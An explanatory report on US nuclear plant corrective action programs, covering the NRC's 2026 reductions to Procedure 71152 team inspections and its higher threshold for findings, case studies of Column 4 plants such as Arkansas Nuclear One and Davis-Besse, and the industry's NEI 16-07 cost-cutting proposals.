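A plant must be able to discipline workers who act recklessly or falsify records, even if they also file reports. But it can treat workers who honestly report a mistake differently from those who try to hide one, and have someone outside the worker's chain of command review any proposed punishment. TVA's 2009 order required a similar review before the company punished anyone. Such a review can stop an unfair punishment, but workers who never hear about it may still assume that filing a report is risky.

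## How does the regulator check the program?

Most of the people who rank a plant's condition reports and approve its root cause analyses work for the licensee. The main outside check on them is the NRC's Inspection Procedure 71152, "Problem Identification and Resolution". Inspectors sample the licensee's decisions rather than ranking reports themselves, and judge whether its program finds, ranks and corrects problems well enough for the NRC to rely on it.

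### Procedure 71152 before the cuts

Under the version that took effect in January 2024, the NRC checked each plant's program in four ways:

| Check | Frequency | Budgeted time | What inspectors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine review | During most other baseline inspections | 10–15 percent of each inspection | Checked that the plant had recorded and properly classified the problems they came across |
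| Trend review | Twice a year | About 20 hours a year | Looked for patterns that might point to a more serious problem |
| Follow-up of selected issues | 4 to 8 issues a year | About 74 hours a year at a two-reactor site | Studied in depth how the plant had dealt with each issue |
| Team inspection | Every two years | About 250 hours | Assessed the whole program, normally with four inspectors |

The NRC's resident inspectors also reviewed new entries daily under separate guidance. An inspector who noticed the weeping valve while watching a pump test would look it up in the plant's database. If it wasn't listed, the plant's staff had missed the leak or kept quiet about it. If it was listed at the lowest level, the inspector could ask why.

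In the trend reviews, inspectors also looked outside the corrective action program. They reviewed lists of repeat repairs and looked for signs that plant staff had become used to a fault, such as an engineer loosening a test's acceptance criteria instead of repairing the equipment.

The team inspection covered the period since the previous team's visit. For some issues, especially slow problems such as pipe erosion and boric acid deposits, the team searched at least five years of records. The NRC had changed the interval between team inspections to two years in January 2002, two months before workers found the hole at Davis-Besse. In response, in 2003 it strengthened the resident inspectors' routine reviews and had inspectors look at long-standing issues every two years.

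Inspectors applied two standards when judging how a plant ranked its condition reports. A single misranked significant condition adverse to quality could count against the plant, but for ordinary conditions inspectors needed "repetitive examples" of poor ranking. The looser standard is reasonable because every screening committee makes some mistakes. But when a committee wrongly ranks a significant condition as ordinary, inspectors have to recognize how serious it is before they can apply the stricter standard.

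The NRC reviewed this inspection area in 2019. According to the revision history in its current procedure, it acted on some of the resulting recommendations in December 2021 by moving the daily review of reports into the residents' general duties. In October 2023 it acted on others by adding guidance for judging a program's effectiveness, and it also added lessons from two troubled plants, Browns Ferry and Fort Calhoun. Between these revisions, the commissioners considered how often teams should visit and kept the two-year interval.

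### From minor to a color

When inspectors find that a licensee has done something badly, they first decide whether the problem is minor. The licensee must still correct a minor violation, but inspectors normally leave it out of their published report. A problem that is more than minor becomes a finding, and the NRC gives it a color, nearly always Green.

Until 2026, inspectors used a set of questions and examples to make the first decision, which was whether a problem was more than minor. They asked, for instance, whether the problem could "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event" or could lead to a more significant safety concern. The NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* acknowledges that the guidance did not define these terms and that inspectors with similar training could interpret them differently.

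One of the guidance's criteria for calling an error more than minor was whether the licensee needed to revise a calculation. If an engineer made an error in a calculation for an emergency pump, an inspector could call it more than minor even if the pump would still work, and the finding would be Green. A more serious error that left the pump unable to do its job could also be rated Green, so a reader of the inspection reports couldn't tell the two apart by color.

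NRC regions differed in how many Green findings they documented, and the gap peaked in 2013. GAO examined these differences that year. After the NRC gave its inspectors new guidance and training in 2015, the gap narrowed and the number of Green findings fell.

Some of this fall probably reflected a change in the inspectors rather than the plants. The NRC separates findings that its inspectors identify from "self-revealed" ones, which become apparent because they affect equipment or operations. Self-revealed findings fell by 25 to 50 percent over about 20 years, depending on the years compared. Inspector-identified findings fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020. The pandemic also disrupted inspections, and the numbers rose again after 2020.

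The NRC therefore has the same difficulty as a plant analyst who sees fewer reports of packing leaks. The training was also given only once, so its influence faded as trained inspectors left.

### 972 findings, 12 of them White

In February 2026, the NRC's staff used a count of findings to argue for ending the regular team inspection. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (SECY-26-0014) reports that inspectors made 972 findings under Procedure 71152 in the most recent ten years, more than under any other procedure. Twelve were White, and none of those came from the team inspection. The staff concluded that inspectors were more likely to find significant problems during daily inspections and the follow-up of selected issues.

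None of the 12 White findings came from a team, but how much that shows depends on how many of the 972 findings came from teams, which the staff didn't give alongside the count. If teams made 10 percent of the findings, and theirs were as likely as any others to be White, there would be a 28 percent chance that none of the 12 came from a team (0.9¹²). If teams made 30 percent, the chance would be only 1.4 percent (0.7¹²), and it would be fair to conclude that teams find fewer serious problems.

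Even then, the difference might result from how inspectors divide the work. Resident inspectors are at the plant when a pump fails, so they usually examine the failure first. A team may arrive a year or more later, and under the procedure it should avoid duplicating samples that other inspectors have completed. It can examine an issue again only for a different purpose, such as checking whether the plant finished the repairs.

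The team is also meant to judge the program as a whole. Crowell objected in *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* that counting White findings "misrepresents the purpose of this team inspection". If a team finds that a screening committee habitually ranks reports too low, and the plant changes the committee's practice before any equipment fails, the inspection has served its purpose, but the staff's count would include it as a Green finding or not at all.

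*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) argues that most findings from engineering inspections are of very low significance because inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing rather than equipment that has already failed. The staff also accepted that inspections can be valuable without producing findings.

But a team that finds nothing serious may be preventing trouble or wasting everyone's time, and the number of serious findings doesn't show which. The NRC could learn more by using its old team reports to check whether plants whose programs the teams criticized later had more White findings than plants whose programs they praised. If the criticized plants did have more, the teams were noticing something important. If there was no difference, the staff's case for ending the inspection would be much stronger. No such comparison appears to have been published.

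### The decision of March 25, 2026

Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) attributes the NRC staff's changes to the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law that required the agency to find ways to match its inspection effort to safety significance, and to Executive Order 14300, which directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens.

The staff proposed that resident inspectors cover the team's subjects in their annual follow-up of selected issues. A regional office could still send a team, but only if it already suspected that a plant's corrective action program was in trouble. The staff promised objective criteria for deciding when to send one.

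The commissioners weren't persuaded. Wright thought that relying on resident inspectors would lose the "fresh perspective" of inspectors from elsewhere (*Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*). Marzano pointed to a 2022 paper on the same inspection, in which the NRC had said that inspectors' other contacts with these programs were no substitute for a dedicated team. Crowell wanted inspectors from outside the site to help keep judgments consistent between plants. He also agreed that the inspection had grown too broad because the NRC kept adding lessons from past events to the procedure.

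In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the Commission kept the team inspection but made it much smaller. Teams will have two fewer inspectors, visit every three years, and examine only the corrective action program. The staff had listed this compromise as an alternative in the NRC's *Other Options Considered for the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program Revision*.

Teams will therefore no longer routinely examine how a plant uses lessons from other plants, how well it audits itself, or whether its workers feel free to raise concerns. Resident inspectors may choose any of these subjects for an annual follow-up but don't have to. They might see no reason to choose the last one at a plant like Watts Bar, where an internal panel rated the climate for raising concerns as a strength in the same month as the unlogged event.

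The smaller team will also have fewer hours to cover a longer period. Suppose a plant files 10,000 reports a year, and its screeners wrongly rank two serious ones as minor each year. If the old team had spent all of its 250 hours rereading randomly selected reports at five minutes each, it could have covered 3,000 of the 20,000 filed in the two years since its last visit. It would have had about a 48 percent chance of reading at least one of the four misranked reports. A new team with 80 hours could cover 960 of the 30,000 filed over three years, and would have about an 18 percent chance of reading at least one of the six misranked reports. Real teams choose reports by risk and do much more than read, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the change.

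The wider package cuts baseline inspection at a typical site by 38 percent, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year in the staff's proposal. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, that reduction includes changes the agency made in 2025 and cuts it has proposed to security inspections, so the March decision accounts for only part of it.

The Commission's changes to the proposal may make the total cut larger. Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* puts the retained team inspection at 35 hours a year, but the Commission also made a new engineering inspection triennial instead of annual, which saves about 117 hours a year. If everything else stayed as the staff proposed, the total would be about 1,163 hours, a cut of 42 percent.

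### A finding now needs an "actual impact"

The Commission also approved a higher threshold for findings. Inspectors now decide whether a problem is minor as part of the process that assigns colors, and a problem generally counts as a finding only if it actually affected safety. For safety systems, this usually means that equipment was inoperable or unavailable. For plant stability, it means something like an unplanned shutdown, and a fault that might have caused one but didn't is minor.

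| Problem | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A maintenance error shuts down the reactor | Finding | Finding |
| A design error leaves an emergency pump inoperable | Finding | Finding |
| A calculation error reduces the pump's margin, but it stays operable | Could be a finding | Normally minor |
| Staff skip a prompt evaluation of equipment that proves operable | Could be a finding | Normally minor |
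| A fault keeps returning after poor repairs, but the equipment stays operable | Could be a finding | Minor, unless headquarters agrees to an exception |

The NRC's new guidance on radiation protection gives a similar example. A plant protects people with several barriers, such as its program for monitoring the water and gas it releases. A lapse is minor if it only slightly weakens a barrier, and more than minor if it makes the barrier ineffective.

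The new threshold should make inspectors more consistent, because two inspectors are more likely to agree on whether a reactor shut down than on whether a fault had the "potential" to cause trouble. It should also make a Green finding more informative. But deciding whether equipment was operable still takes judgment, and the licensee usually makes that judgment first.

The skipped operability determination that led to the 2025 Green finding at Davis-Besse would probably be minor under the new threshold, because the inspectors didn't conclude that any equipment was inoperable. Skipping a determination may also leave inspectors without the evidence they need for a finding.

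The boric acid on the Davis-Besse lid in 2000 would have been a hard case too. Inspectors could have seen that staff weren't following the plant's own procedure, but nobody yet knew that the lid was corroding. The new rules allow exceptions, if headquarters agrees, for problems that are novel, keep recurring without effective correction, or involve a substantial loss of margin. An inspector could have used the exception for recurring problems, but only after recognizing that the deposits had a cause the plant hadn't corrected.

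The staff's first draft would have left out some inoperable equipment. After colleagues objected, the staff revised it to cover all inoperable equipment. Inspectors will also be able to list "noteworthy" corrective action documents at the back of their reports. The list, which has no effect on enforcement, will give each document's number and a short description so that later inspectors can check whether the plant fixed the problem.

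Some of the NRC's staff still disagreed. The paper's sign-off page lists Region III, which oversees Midwestern plants including Davis-Besse, as not concurring, and the agency hasn't published the formal objection to the new screening. Crowell's vote describes a dissenting staff view that the higher threshold, combined with the loss of the team inspection, would leave problems unaddressed until they became more significant. The Commission kept a team, which addressed the concern about the inspection but not the one about the threshold.

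Fewer findings will also make it harder for the NRC to find patterns. The agency labels findings by cause, such as poor evaluation of problems, and looks for causes that keep appearing at a plant. Suppose six findings with the same cause count as a pattern, and a plant usually has eight. If the higher threshold removes half of them, the remaining four no longer count as a pattern, even though nothing at the plant has changed. The staff recognized this and plans to revise the number of findings that counts as a pattern.

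### The case for inspecting less

The industry's safety record supports some reduction in inspections. According to the staff's paper, the yearly number of precursors fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. The average yearly number of scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns, has been roughly half as high since 2020 as in the first five years of the Reactor Oversight Process, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings worse than Green has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than in 2000–2014. Thirteen reactors closed during the period and four started or restarted, but the staff found essentially the same trends per reactor.

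Inspection hours at a typical site fell only 7 percent, from 2,165 a year in 2000 to 2,012. Weaver, in *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, considered the gap between this small drop and the larger improvement in the safety record a good reason to cut hours. Crowell called the comparison somewhat misleading, because hours had risen to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 before coming down. Even so, the safety record improved by much more than the hours fell.

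The trends in precursors and scrams are useful evidence because a plant can't easily hide a shutdown. Plants have also added backup equipment and removed parts whose failure alone could cause a shutdown. These improvements make many mistakes less dangerous, and they will remain even if inspectors visit less often.

But the improvement happened while the NRC was inspecting more, so the record can't show how plants will perform with less inspection. The staff acknowledged that it couldn't calculate how many hours of inspection are enough. The trends also cover the industry as a whole, while inspectors have to find individual plants that are getting worse.

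The figures are weaker evidence about corrective action programs in particular. The staff attributed much of the fall in serious findings to plant modifications that reduced the risk from any given equipment failure. Screening committees could therefore be making as many mistakes as in 2000, and the resulting findings would still get colors that indicate lower risk.

Shrinking the team inspection also saves relatively little. It took about 125 hours a year per site and now takes about 24, so the saving across 54 sites is roughly 5,400 hours a year, or about three people's working time, excluding preparation and travel. If each hour costs $1,000, including the time plant staff spend with inspectors, the NRC and the industry would save $5.4 million a year, less than 1 percent of what the Davis-Besse shutdown cost FirstEnergy. The fuller inspection would pay for itself if it prevented one such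 loss about every 120 years.

It might not prevent even that many, since the NRC had inspectors at Davis-Besse while the lid corroded. Still, the case for a smaller team is weaker than the case for cutting inspections in general. Under the higher threshold, inspectors write down fewer minor problems and leave more of them entirely to the plant's own program, so it is more important to check what the plant does with them.

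### The new rules so far

The NRC issued the new version of Procedure 71152 on May 1, 2026, and scheduled a training session for inspectors six days later. Obadina and Siwy listed 105 to 121 hours for each team inspection. On September 1, the agency cut the time to 64 to 81 hours so that two inspectors could finish in a week.

Some of the time cut from other checks goes to following up selected issues. Inspectors follow up seven to nine issues a year, up from four to eight, and have 90 to 110 hours to study them. They may also record minor violations in the trend review, so some problems below the new threshold will still appear in public reports. The total time for trend reviews, follow-ups and team visits to check corrective action at a two-reactor site falls by about a third, from 219 hours a year to around 146.

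The NRC has been adding the new threshold to its manual in stages. *Change Notice 26-035* (2026), dated August 3, covers workers' exposure to radiation, and *Change Notice 26-036* (2026), issued four days later, covers releases and shipments of radioactive material. The first notice also gives some findings a less severe color rating. A "substantial potential for overexposure" used to be grounds for a finding worse than Green, but now it only shows that a problem is more than minor.

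The staff aims to review the effects by December 2028. The Commission also asked for an assessment of how these changes combine with the other new rules under the executive order. The commissioners told the staff it could adjust inspections again if safety performance declined significantly.

A decline in plant performance would be hard to detect from the most serious findings. At the past rate of 12 White findings in ten years, the procedure would produce about three between mid-2026 and the end of 2028. If the cuts doubled the true rate, the expected number would be six, with about a 45 percent chance of five or fewer. Green findings are more common, but the higher threshold will reduce their number even if plants get worse.

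The December 2028 review will also come too early to cover a full round of the new team inspections. Marzano expected the three-year cycle to end in December 2029 and wanted a second assessment then. Crowell asked the staff to track the new threshold as inspectors use it and to complete a first evaluation by the end of 2027. He also wanted a later review to check, using the teams' results, how plants were handling the problems that inspectors now call minor.

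## What happens when a program breaks down?

The NRC does not give a corrective action program its own color rating. It moves plants between the columns of its Action Matrix by counting inspection findings and performance indicators worse than Green, so a program can decline for years before the plant's column changes. Once a plant reaches Column 4, the NRC examines the program much more closely than it does at other operating plants.

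### How a plant gets into Column 4, and out

The NRC groups its findings and indicators into areas called cornerstones. One covers events that disrupt plant operations, such as unplanned shutdowns, and another covers the systems that respond to those events. The NRC puts a plant in Column 4 if it has a single Red result, several Yellow results, poor results in two cornerstones at once, or poor results in one cornerstone for too long.

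The plant may keep running, but the NRC has to send a team under Inspection Procedure 95003. Under the 2022 version, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs*, inspectors first decide quickly whether the plant is safe enough to keep operating. A full team, mostly from other regions and headquarters, then checks whether the licensee has found the causes of its serious findings and how far those causes extend.

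The team also judges whether the corrective action program can prevent a further decline. It examines the plant's audits, its use of lessons from elsewhere, and whether the plant puts enough people and money into its maintenance backlog. It asks whether workers can dispute a technical decision and whether they hear what happened to the problems they reported. Other inspectors test the design and condition of selected safety systems. The licensee must have an outside party assess its safety culture, and the NRC makes its own assessment. Finally, the team considers whether the NRC itself noticed the decline and responded in time.

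To leave Column 4, the licensee carries out a recovery plan. The NRC can record the plan's main commitments in a confirmatory action letter and send inspectors back until the licensee has met them.

| Plant | In Column 4 from | Findings that put it there | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Beach, Wisconsin | 2003 | Red findings on the pumps that supply the steam generators in an emergency | More than three years |
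| Palo Verde, Arizona | 2007 | Yellow for air in emergency cooling pipes; White for an unreliable emergency diesel generator | About two years |
| Browns Ferry, Alabama (Unit 1) | 2011 | Red for an emergency cooling valve that didn't open | More than two years |
| Arkansas Nuclear One (both units) | March 2015 | Yellow for a dropped generator part; Yellow for poor flood barriers | About three years |

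Most of these findings concerned emergency equipment or flood barriers. Such equipment does little in normal operation, so a fault can stay hidden for a long time. At Browns Ferry, for example, operators were cooling down Unit 1 for refueling on October 23, 2010, when a valve in one of two emergency cooling loops failed to open. According to the NRC's *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011), the unit had been out of compliance since March 13, 2009, more than 19 months earlier. The NRC (2011) blamed inadequate design control and maintenance.

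TVA appealed, but the finding stood. ENR's *NRC Will Rule by Month's End on TVA Nuclear Plant's Safety Status* describes it as the first Red finding since 2003. By the end of 2012, the NRC had also moved Unit 2 into the column for plants with one degraded cornerstone. TVA (2013) therefore presented a recovery plan that went well beyond the valve to cover safety culture and equipment reliability across the plant. A 23-person NRC team inspected the plant that May, and TVA agreed to a list of corrective actions in August, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *TVA Agrees to Browns Ferry Corrective Actions* (2013).

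### Arkansas Nuclear One

On March 31, 2013, a temporary rig at Arkansas Nuclear One collapsed while lifting the stator, the 525-ton stationary part of Unit 1's main generator. The stator fell about 30 feet, and the accident killed one worker and injured eight. Unit 1 lost outside power for six days, and Unit 2 shut down automatically. Water from a broken fire main leaked past worn hatch seals and through a partly open drain valve into a supposedly watertight cooling pump room. The leak exposed the poor flood barriers that led to the second set of Yellow findings. The NRC's inspection report, *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2016), traces the plant's decline to 2007.

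Entergy cut staff across its plants in 2007 and again in 2013, using a standard model that made no allowance for a site with two reactors of different designs, such as Arkansas Nuclear One. Staffing there went from average for a two-reactor site to below average, while the industry average rose. Managers were supposed to remove unnecessary work at the same time, but didn't. Many experienced people then retired, and by 2016 nearly half the engineers had less than five years' experience at a nuclear plant.

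In 2013, Entergy cut a quarter of the training staff and left one permanent engineer to maintain the models used to estimate accident risk. The plant was supposed to update these models every four years, but it didn't update Unit 1's between July 2009 and April 2016. Entergy also cut the staff who managed the corrective action program. Many of the coordinators who processed condition reports for their departments were working 40 percent or more overtime.

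The plant's backlog of overdue maintenance included both unfinished repairs and completed work with unfinished paperwork. Before the inspection, staff reviewed the completed work and closed more than 2,500 work orders per reactor. That left about 500 per reactor, which was typical of other plants. But the team assigned to reduce the rest did the easiest jobs first instead of the most important ones, partly because it lacked the people and planning for complex repairs. The backlog could therefore shrink while the equipment in the worst condition remained unrepaired.

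In September 2014, the plant revised its procedure to require screeners to separate "adverse" conditions from "non-adverse" ones, which fell outside the program and could be closed without action. The inspectors reviewed approximately 78 reports that screeners had labeled non-adverse and found that 11, or 14 percent, should have been labeled adverse. The sample wasn't random, so the rate among all reports labeled non-adverse could have been higher or lower.

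One misclassified report described an unexplained alarm for water in a room containing emergency equipment. Staff drained the room and closed the report. When the alarm returned, they found a leak in the cooling water system that had gone uncorrected for about six months.

The screeners had received no training on the new categories. They were supposed to call a report adverse unless everyone at the first screening meeting agreed that it wasn't, but they postponed disputed reports to the next meeting instead. Managers then reviewed the results and changed 13 percent of the classifications. Figures for how often two groups of screeners disagree are rare, and this one is probably too low, because the managers could see the first group's answers and still let some of the mistakes through.

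Between June 2015 and February 2016, 43 condition reports bypassed the control room's check on whether equipment was operable. Staff filed 12 further reports about these omissions and carried out the missing checks each time, but they didn't recognize the pattern.

The board that reviewed root cause evaluations could be demanding. Inspectors watched it reject a report on a Unit 1 shutdown for the fourth time. But most of the questions came from one member, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether the board would be effective without that person. Some evaluators had taken a 40-hour training course, while others had eight hours of training.

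When the plant investigated its own decline, it mostly blamed its leaders' behavior. It attributed the misclassified reports to poor standards, for example, and overlooked the new categories and the missing training. When it reviewed completed corrective actions, it tended to check that staff had done the work without checking that the problem was solved.

In 2015 the plant approved 124 new permanent positions and hired 128 contractors to help with the recovery. It brought in experienced mentors, changed its software so that every condition report went to the control room, and planned to check every two years that the corrective action program had enough staff. Hiring was slower than you might infer from these numbers, because the plant had trouble finding experienced people and was holding back most of the further increases its staffing studies recommended.

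The NRC closed the last commitments on corrective action, staffing and training after a follow-up inspection in January 2018. The NRC's *Briefing on Results of the Agency Action Review Meeting* later reported the plant's return to Column 1. Pilgrim also returned from Column 4 to Column 1, but only shortly before it closed permanently, according to Entergy's *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station Returned to Normal Regulatory Oversight*.

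### Good enough to restart Davis-Besse?

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years after the discovery of the hole in the reactor's lid. A special NRC panel oversaw its recovery and kept a checklist of matters to settle before the reactor could restart. Item 3.a was the corrective action program. Eleven inspectors and contractors worked on this item over ten months and reviewed how the plant had dealt with several hundred conditions adverse to quality.

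In March 2004, the NRC (2004) closed the item. The same letter reported 26 Green violations that the agency did not formally cite and one minor violation outside the color system. The agency did cite two other Green violations because the plant had failed to correct them after they were identified, which is a corrective action program's main job. One of the two concerned a valve in a cooling water line. Staff measured the flow to test whether the valve opened fully and got 9,718 gallons a minute, less than the required 10,000.

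The panel reasoned that each violation had very low safety significance and that the program was "sufficiently acceptable for plant restart". That standard is lower than requiring a program without serious weaknesses, but it is defensible. The plant was reexamining its old designs, so a team that looked closely was bound to find many old errors. Waiting for an inspection with no violations could have kept the reactor shut indefinitely without making it much safer.

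But the inspectors also looked at the violations together and found two weaknesses behind them: poor apparent cause evaluations and poor engineering calculations. The first was much like the weakness that had for years let staff blame flange leaks. The plant had also suspended its trending program early in the shutdown and was slow to resume it. The inspectors couldn't judge whether the plant's remedies for significant problems had lasted, because too few remedies had been in place for the six months that the plant's own reviews required. One of the team's senior inspectors did not concur in the letter.

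The NRC dealt with these doubts by continuing extra inspections through 2009, when it was satisfied that FirstEnergy had addressed the organizational problems, according to the agency's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The recovery took about seven years, and the reactor was back in service for five of them. FirstEnergy also paid more than $5 million in NRC fines and $28 million in a settlement with the Department of Justice.

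### Which came first?

The faults that inspectors found in these plants' corrective action programs are weak evidence that the programs caused the failures. Inspectors examined the programs so closely only because something had already failed, and a team that large would probably find faults at any plant.

A comparison of inspection hours gives no sign that inspectors made findings more easily at Arkansas Nuclear One than elsewhere. If each of the 27 inspectors there spent three 40-hour weeks on site, the team worked about 3,240 hours and made 16 Green findings, or about one every 200 hours. Under Procedure 71152, the routine check on corrective action, inspectors made 972 findings in ten years, an average of about 1.8 a year at each of 54 sites. The trend reviews, follow-ups and team visits under that procedure took about 219 hours a year at a two-reactor site, so inspectors made roughly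 one finding every 120 hours. The comparison is crude because the large team covered much more than corrective action and some of the routine findings came from other inspections.

The plant introduced the "non-adverse" category about 17 months after the stator fell, so confusion over the category can't have caused the accident or the poor flood barriers. The inspectors found no immediate danger in the misclassified reports, and none of the 43 reports that bypassed the control room involved inoperable equipment. The inspectors concluded that the program was adequate to support nuclear safety.

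The evidence for an older failure is better. In 2012, after the NRC criticized the plant for making unsafe assumptions in its decisions, staff reviewed 18 NRC findings from the previous five years. They concluded that managers had failed to recognize a cultural problem, and they drew up a remedy. In March 2013, the plant used a lifting rig that nobody had load-tested because staff had decided a test wasn't necessary. This was the kind of assumption the remedy was meant to prevent. The plant later admitted that the remedy hadn't changed how people, including managers of large projects, made high-risk decisions. A better remedy might not have reached the people planning the lift in time, but the program had identified the right weakness before the accident and failed to correct it.

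In a smaller case, just before and during the NRC's inspection, a concern that didn't get into the corrective action program led fairly directly to a shutdown. In the fall of 2015, mechanics working on a valve in Unit 2's emergency cooling system had doubts about its condition, but these never reached engineering or the managers running the outage. The reactor started up with the valve leaking, and the leak grew until the plant had to shut the reactor down on February 23, 2016.

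Staff shortages may explain much of the rest. A plant with too few people will postpone maintenance and write poor evaluations, so its equipment and its corrective action program can decline together without either causing the other. If so, a new screening procedure would do little for the equipment unless the plant also hired mechanics and engineers.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

The NRC's color-coded ratings gave little warning of problems at Arkansas Nuclear One. Both sets of Yellow findings arose from the accident, and the White indicator for unplanned shutdowns at Unit 2 came more than a year later.

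Audits gave plenty of warning, but the warnings did not distinguish the plant from others. After a routine inspection, the NRC (2001) noted that the plant's own auditors wanted better root cause evaluations, more timely condition reports and smaller backlogs. Inspectors made similar criticisms 15 years later. Auditors at many plants that never came near Column 4 have surely written the same things, and in 2001 the inspectors reasonably judged that the plant was identifying its problems adequately.

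Comparisons with other plants were more informative. Arkansas Nuclear One had fewer staff than similar sites, spent less on capital projects from 2006 to 2012, and consistently planned shorter refueling outages. At the time, these differences could easily have looked like efficiency. The NRC's 2012 criticism of the plant's assumptions was more specific, because it concerned a problem that inspectors had already found.

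These signs were picked out after a plant had failed, so they would work less well as predictions. Suppose that four of 54 sites are heading for Column 4, and that all four have unusually low staffing and spending, as do 12 of the other 50. Only a quarter of the sites with that profile would be in serious trouble. That share is too small to justify moving a plant to a higher column, but it would be a good reason to inspect the sites with that profile first.

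## What happened when the industry cut the workload?

Entergy cut staff at Arkansas Nuclear One but left the unnecessary work in place. In December 2015, the industry set out to remove such work through a cost-cutting campaign called Delivering the Nuclear Promise, and corrective action programs were one of its targets. Some reactors had closed because they couldn't compete on price. The average cost of generating nuclear electricity had risen 28 percent in 12 years, to $36.27 per megawatt-hour, according to the Utilities Service Alliance, a group of plant operators.

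The campaign aimed to cut costs by 30 percent by 2018. A senior official at the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) recalled in E&E News' *'We're not going to cost cut our way out of this problem'* that executives had wanted an "audacious, motivational goal". By his account, the figure didn't come from adding up the work that plants could safely drop.

### Why the program looked overloaded

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own standards body, thought plants relied too heavily on new procedures, processes and meetings to fix poor performance. Each addition might be sensible, but together they kept supervisors away from operations and maintenance. INPO called this "cumulative impact" and named the corrective action program as one of four areas to cut back, as the Utilities Service Alliance explained when it adopted INPO's advice.

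Handling a report on a minor problem can take longer than fixing the problem. A worker can replace a faded label on an office heating valve in ten minutes, but if the problem is in the corrective action program, someone has to review the report, screen it, assign an owner and a due date, code it and close it. If that takes an hour and a plant gets 4,000 such reports a year, handling them takes 4,000 hours, about a year's work for two people, while replacing the labels takes fewer than 700. The plant may also attach extra actions to a report, such as a reminder to all staff or a new step in a procedure. The alliance wanted its members to assign fewer of these "low-value" actions, though it didn't say how many there were.

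NEI's *EB 16-10*, one of the campaign's "efficiency bulletins", told plants to reserve the program for the most significant issues and handle the rest through other approved processes, with a target date of December 2016. One such process is work management, which plants use to plan and schedule repairs. *EB 16-15a* covered the screening of work entering that system, including the choice of the cheapest way to do each job. A third bulletin, *EB 17-14*, asked managers to adopt common practices and tools for resolving problems with less paperwork.

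Sending the faded label to work management is lawful because Criterion XVI doesn't cover office heating, but sorting thousands of reports correctly is difficult. When Arkansas Nuclear One tried it, inspectors found that about 14 percent of the "non-adverse" reports they checked were in the wrong category. At that rate, a plant that moved 4,000 reports a year out of its program would wrongly move about 560. At a quarter of that rate, it would still wrongly move 140.

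### NEI 16-07 and its matrix

NEI went further in a draft report, NEI 16-07, which it sent to the NRC on May 31, 2017. Under the draft, plants could also send some conditions adverse to quality to other processes, and staff could enter them there without first filing them in the corrective action program.

The draft also contained a matrix for choosing the depth of an investigation. For significant conditions adverse to quality, it worked as follows, according to the NRC's *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Observations on the Nuclear Energy Institute's Draft* (2017):

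| Risk | Cause judged clear | Cause judged ambiguous or complex |
|---|---|---|
| High | Shorter investigation | Root cause analysis |
| Medium or low | Shorter investigation | Shorter investigation |

Xcel had used a similar test for its level B reports, but not normally for level A. NEI applied the idea to every condition in the more serious legal class, so a plant could skip root cause analysis even for a high-risk condition if it thought it already knew the cause.

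NEI told the NRC that the draft was consistent with federal requirements and was being sent for information only. It didn't plan to ask for an endorsement, but it wanted the industry to treat the report as binding. Athar (2017), *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Working Group Public Meeting*, reports that NEI planned to issue it as a "Red Bulletin", which every licensee must adopt as written if 80 percent vote for it. For bulletins in general, NEI's *Summaries of Nuclear Industry Efficiency Bulletins* leaves the pace and scope to each company. EB 17-14 has almost the same title as NEI 16-07 and was probably the bulletin used to issue it, but its public summary doesn't state whether adoption was compulsory.

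### The NRC's four observations

The NRC did not formally review the project but watched it closely. In August, the agency's *Receipt of Nuclear Energy Institute Draft Technical Report NEI 16-07* (2017) called an effective corrective action program "fundamental" to its oversight of plants. Its staff attended NEI's briefings for the industry and held a public meeting. On December 22, the agency sent NEI four observations.

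One of the NRC's concerns was about the matrix. Criterion XVI requires a licensee to determine the cause of every significant condition adverse to quality, regardless of risk. A shorter investigation is enough if it finds the cause, but the NRC warned that a plant with an inadequate analysis might fail to correct it. The NRC also warned that NEI's approach would usually require case-by-case judgments of compliance.

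The matrix's column for clear causes is the more worrying one, because staff must judge whether the cause is clear before they investigate. At Davis-Besse, leaking flanges seemed a clear cause of the boric acid deposits, so the matrix would have led to a shorter investigation even if staff had ranked the deposits as high risk.

Still, investigating every apparently clear cause in depth takes a lot of work. In an invented example, plants have 100 significant conditions whose causes look clear, but the obvious cause is wrong in ten. If root cause analyses would expose eight of the ten mistakes and shorter investigations only four, doing 100 long investigations would catch four more mistakes. At 300 extra hours per investigation, that is 7,500 hours for each additional mistake caught, or nearly four people's work for a year. This could be worthwhile when the fault might disable emergency cooling,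 but a plant would probably do better to spend a few hours trying to disprove the obvious cause before deciding how deeply to investigate.

The NRC also questioned a passage in which NEI would have let a plant limit the consequences of a recurrence if it couldn't eliminate the problem, or couldn't practically do so. For example, a plant that can't keep all river debris out of a cooling pump might install a strainer that workers can clean while the pump runs. This is a reasonable precaution, but the NRC pointed out that Criterion XVI requires action "to preclude repetition", with no exception for impractical remedies. Plants could also start to call a remedy impractical because it is expensive.

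The NRC also noted that moving problems out of the program could make it harder for licensees and inspectors to see adverse trends and the combined effect of backlogs. If half of a plant's packing leaks went straight into work management and nobody counted them there, trending would be affected as if half the leaks had been given the wrong code. In the earlier example, miscoding half the leaks lengthened the average wait for an alarm from nine months to 19.

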